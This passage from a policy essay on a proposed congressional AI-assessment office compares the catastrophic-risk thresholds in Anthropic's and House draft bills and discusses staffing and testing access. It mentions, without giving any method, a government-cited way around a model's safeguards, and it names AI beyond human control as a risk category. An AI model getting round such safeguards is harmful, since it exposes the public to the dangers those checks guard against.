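Many members have not tried the simpler tools either. Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026), in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, spoke to more than two dozen members and governors who said they never or rarely used AI. They included Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate's armed services committee, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles much technology law. The interviews were not a random sample, so they do not show how common non-users are. Beyer, by contrast, went back to school for a master's degree in machine learning.

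Pallone replied that nobody needs to take heroin to know that the law should regulate it. That is partly fair, because an hour with a chatbot would teach a member very little about whether a model could help make a biological weapon. But it would teach them more about ordinary errors, which matter because staff have started to rely on these tools. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna had pasted a chatbot's answer into the public summary of a defense amendment, including the time stamp and the words "Claude responded".

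### Two weeks on one sentence

The new office could spend two weeks studying one provision of Anthropic's draft bill. The provision, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, would let the government block a model only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), citing an earlier Politico report, adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon the model created or released, an AI beyond human control, or a cyberattack.

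If a member asked the office whether this limit is sensible, a specialist could trace the numbers in two weeks. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan uses the same two figures to define a "catastrophic risk", as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports, and California law already has a similar definition. But the House draft counts any "foreseeable and material" risk, and requires companies to explain publicly how they assess it. Anthropic's draft allows a model to be blocked only if the same amount of harm is also imminent, and the word "imminent" matters much more than the numbers.

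The specialist could also compare the causes. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that the House definition covers weapons of mass destruction in general, cyberattacks, and harmful actions that an AI takes without meaningful human oversight. A model that helped someone make nerve gas would presumably count under the House draft but not under Anthropic's, if the press accounts of the three causes are complete. Four invented cases show how the two tests differ.

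| Invented case | A catastrophic risk in the House draft? | Could the government block the model under Anthropic's draft? |
|---|---|---|
| A 5% chance that the model helps a group kill thousands with a virus within two years | Probably | Probably not, because the harm is not imminent |
| The model is helping a group prepare a nerve gas attack on a crowd next week | Yes | Apparently not, because the weapon is not biological |
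| An agent beyond human control is stopping card payments, with $2 billion in lost business | Unclear, because the draft counts property damage | Probably, if lost business counts as damages |
| The model is helping criminals disable a hospital, with ten deaths likely | No | No |

A page with this table would let the member ask Anthropic why the draft leaves out chemical weapons, whether lost business counts, and how soon counts as "imminent". It could also include new wording, such as "material" in place of "imminent", and explain what that would change.

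The office should also tell the member how the draft compares with Anthropic's earlier position. In June Anthropic (2026) published a framework with several options for stopping unsafe models. Under one, an agency could act if an evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", or if a company had skipped a required evaluation. The framework mentions imminent risk mainly as a reason to let the agency act before a court has ruled. Bloomberg quotes a statement that the draft represents the framework's proposals, but this provision, as reported, is narrower. The office should check whether the draft deals with skipped evaluations elsewhere.

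The member would also want to know that in June the government required its approval before any foreign national could use two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said this forced it to switch them off for everyone. FGS Global reports that the government cited a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. A rule that allowed such orders only in cases of imminent mass harm would probably have made this one harder to justify. This history helps explain why a company might want the limit, but it is not a reason to reject the proposal, since Anthropic may have been right about the flaw.

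### What a full assessment could add

A good two-week answer would explain the sentence but would not establish whether the rule would work. That requires finding out whether any test can show that a catastrophe is imminent, and a full assessment of that question could be worth its cost.

The assessors could collect past incidents and ask what the developer and the government knew a week, a month and six months before each one. If the warning signs usually appeared only days ahead, a rule that allowed action only against an imminent threat would often be too late, especially if the government had to go to court first. If they appeared months ahead, the government could act on a weaker standard without much guesswork. The assessors could also have outside specialists repeat the tests developers rely on, to see whether different teams get the same results for the same model.

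They would also need to study the costs of blocking. Suppose a model might cause $50 billion of harm, and blocking it for three months would prevent the harm but cost its users and maker $500 million. On a simple comparison of expected costs, blocking is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 1%, because 1% of $50 billion is $500 million. Few people would call harm imminent if it had a 1% chance of happening. A rule that in practice required a 50% chance would allow up to $25 billion of expected harm to avoid a $500 million loss.

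These numbers are made up, and the real ones would be very uncertain. Blocking the model would also prevent benefits that are hard to value in dollars, such as medical research that people would have done with it. Still, the example shows that members need to ask about the chance of harm and the cost of delay. The office could estimate both, give a range for each, and say how much the answer depends on them.

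The office could not tell members how to weigh the risks of AI against the harms of regulating it. Some members would give up a lot of innovation to avoid a small chance of mass death, while others would worry more about a government that could stop a company from selling its product because of a disputed test. The draft's thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion reflect a judgment of this kind. The Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $14 million when it decides on safety rules, so by its method preventing 50 deaths is worth about $700 million, not far below $1 billion. The office could point out that the two thresholds are roughly consistent, but it is up to elected members to decide whether the right number of deaths is 50 or five.

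### Keeping up with the field

If Lieu had asked for a full assessment in July 2026, when the kill switch bill appeared, it would have arrived between January and July 2028 at OTA's usual pace. A two-week answer would have arrived in early August, before the September debate. Anthropic's framework would have companies publish a new report on their models' risks at least every six months, so three or four newer reports would appear before a full assessment came out.

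The office should choose subjects that change slowly. A ranking of the most dangerous models would be useless within months. A study of what outside testing can prove, how much access a tester needs, or how quickly a court can act would probably stay useful for years, as OTA's arithmetic on screening employees has. Quick responses could then cover the newest models and refer back to the longer study.

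Staffing the office may be harder. At CBO's average salary of about $168,000, it could attract economists and perhaps some academics, but leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. Some of those researchers would still come for a year out of interest or a sense of duty. The office could therefore hardly avoid using experts on leave from industry, who have the most serious conflicts of interest.

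Anthropic's framework proposes useful rules for the private evaluators who would test companies' models. Evaluators would have to disclose their funding and shareholdings and certify that they were independent. The framework also suggests a waiting period before they could take a job with a developer. The new office could adopt the same rules for its visitors, but each rule would shrink an already small group of candidates, and a waiting period makes no sense for someone who is due to return to a company. The office would probably do better to have people on leave from industry explain how things work, and leave the final wording on any company's proposal to permanent staff.

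### Getting information out of companies and agencies

Much of what Congress needs to know concerns models that companies have not released and tests they have not published. The 1972 Act gives the office some power to obtain this information. The office's Board can issue subpoenas, and executive agencies must give the office information and technical help on request.

A subpoena could obtain a company's test results, internal emails or incident reports. It would be less suited to getting several weeks of working access to an unreleased model, which requires the company's engineers to cooperate. Companies might also doubt the threat of a subpoena, because the Board is evenly divided between the parties. OTA normally asked for information and promised confidentiality, and the new office would probably do the same.

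The Act also forbids the office to operate laboratories or test facilities itself. This made sense in 1972, when Congress presumably wanted to avoid an expensive duplicate of the government's own laboratories, but it could be a real handicap for work on AI. The office could surely put questions to a released chatbot, but it might not be allowed to run a cluster of computers to test for dangerous abilities. It could pay a university or a private evaluator to do the work, but that would quickly use up a small budget. The clause is worth reviewing if Congress is amending the Act anyway.

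The executive branch already has a body for such tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, was serving in June 2026 as a voluntary testing ground for developers, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would give the center a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year, five times the larger sum proposed for the new office. The center's director would also license the independent organizations that would audit large developers twice a year. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the U.S. attorney general or state attorneys general, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

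Trump also signed an order in June telling agencies to develop a classified process for assessing the most advanced models. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes the order as formally voluntary but says it goes further than any earlier federal intervention in the industry. Hawley said in September that the administration was already doing some testing informally, and he wanted a law to make sure it continued.

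Congress therefore has little need for a second testing center. But if it relies only on the existing Center, it will be taking the word of an agency that answers to the president, as George Miller's committee did in 1963. The Center's staff may be excellent, but they work for a president who has called the danger a hoax, and a later president might have reasons to exaggerate it. The new office could request the Center's results under the 1972 Act and tell members whether the tests support what the administration says about them. Its staff would need security clearances, and the office might then be unable to share some of its reasons with the members who asked.

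In the dispute over Fable 5, for example, the government told Congress that the flaw was dangerous, and the company said it was not. An office with two or three specialists could have asked both for their evidence and perhaps told members within two weeks that one side was clearly right or that the evidence was too thin to say. Either answer would have been more useful than another statement from the government or the company.

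### Would members use the advice?

The best direct evidence is a randomized trial that Max Crowley and colleagues published in 2021, *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*. They randomly assigned some congressional offices to a program that connected them with researchers on child and family policy, and compared them with offices that did not take part. They also assigned the researchers at random. Afterward, the offices in the program placed more value on research for understanding issues, and the bills their members introduced drew on research more often.

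This suggests that personal help can change what congressional staff do, which is encouraging for the new office. Because the offices were assigned at random, the usual objection that offices which seek out researchers were already more interested in evidence does not apply. But child and family policy attracts far fewer lobbyists than AI, and a bill that refers to research is not necessarily a better bill, or one that passes. The offices' views of research were also self-reported, and staff who had just received help may have wanted to be polite.

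The program's method may be its most useful part for the sponsors of the 2026 bill. The organizers went to the offices, asked what they were working on and found researchers to match. OTA's staff did something similar with committees but rarely with ordinary members. A new office that waited for requests would hear mostly from people like Beyer, who need its help least.

Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, might make use of the office. She told Otterbein and colleagues that she does not use AI and needs a "primer" on it. Democrats are taking over the House, so she may soon chair the committee, which would have to approve the office's money.
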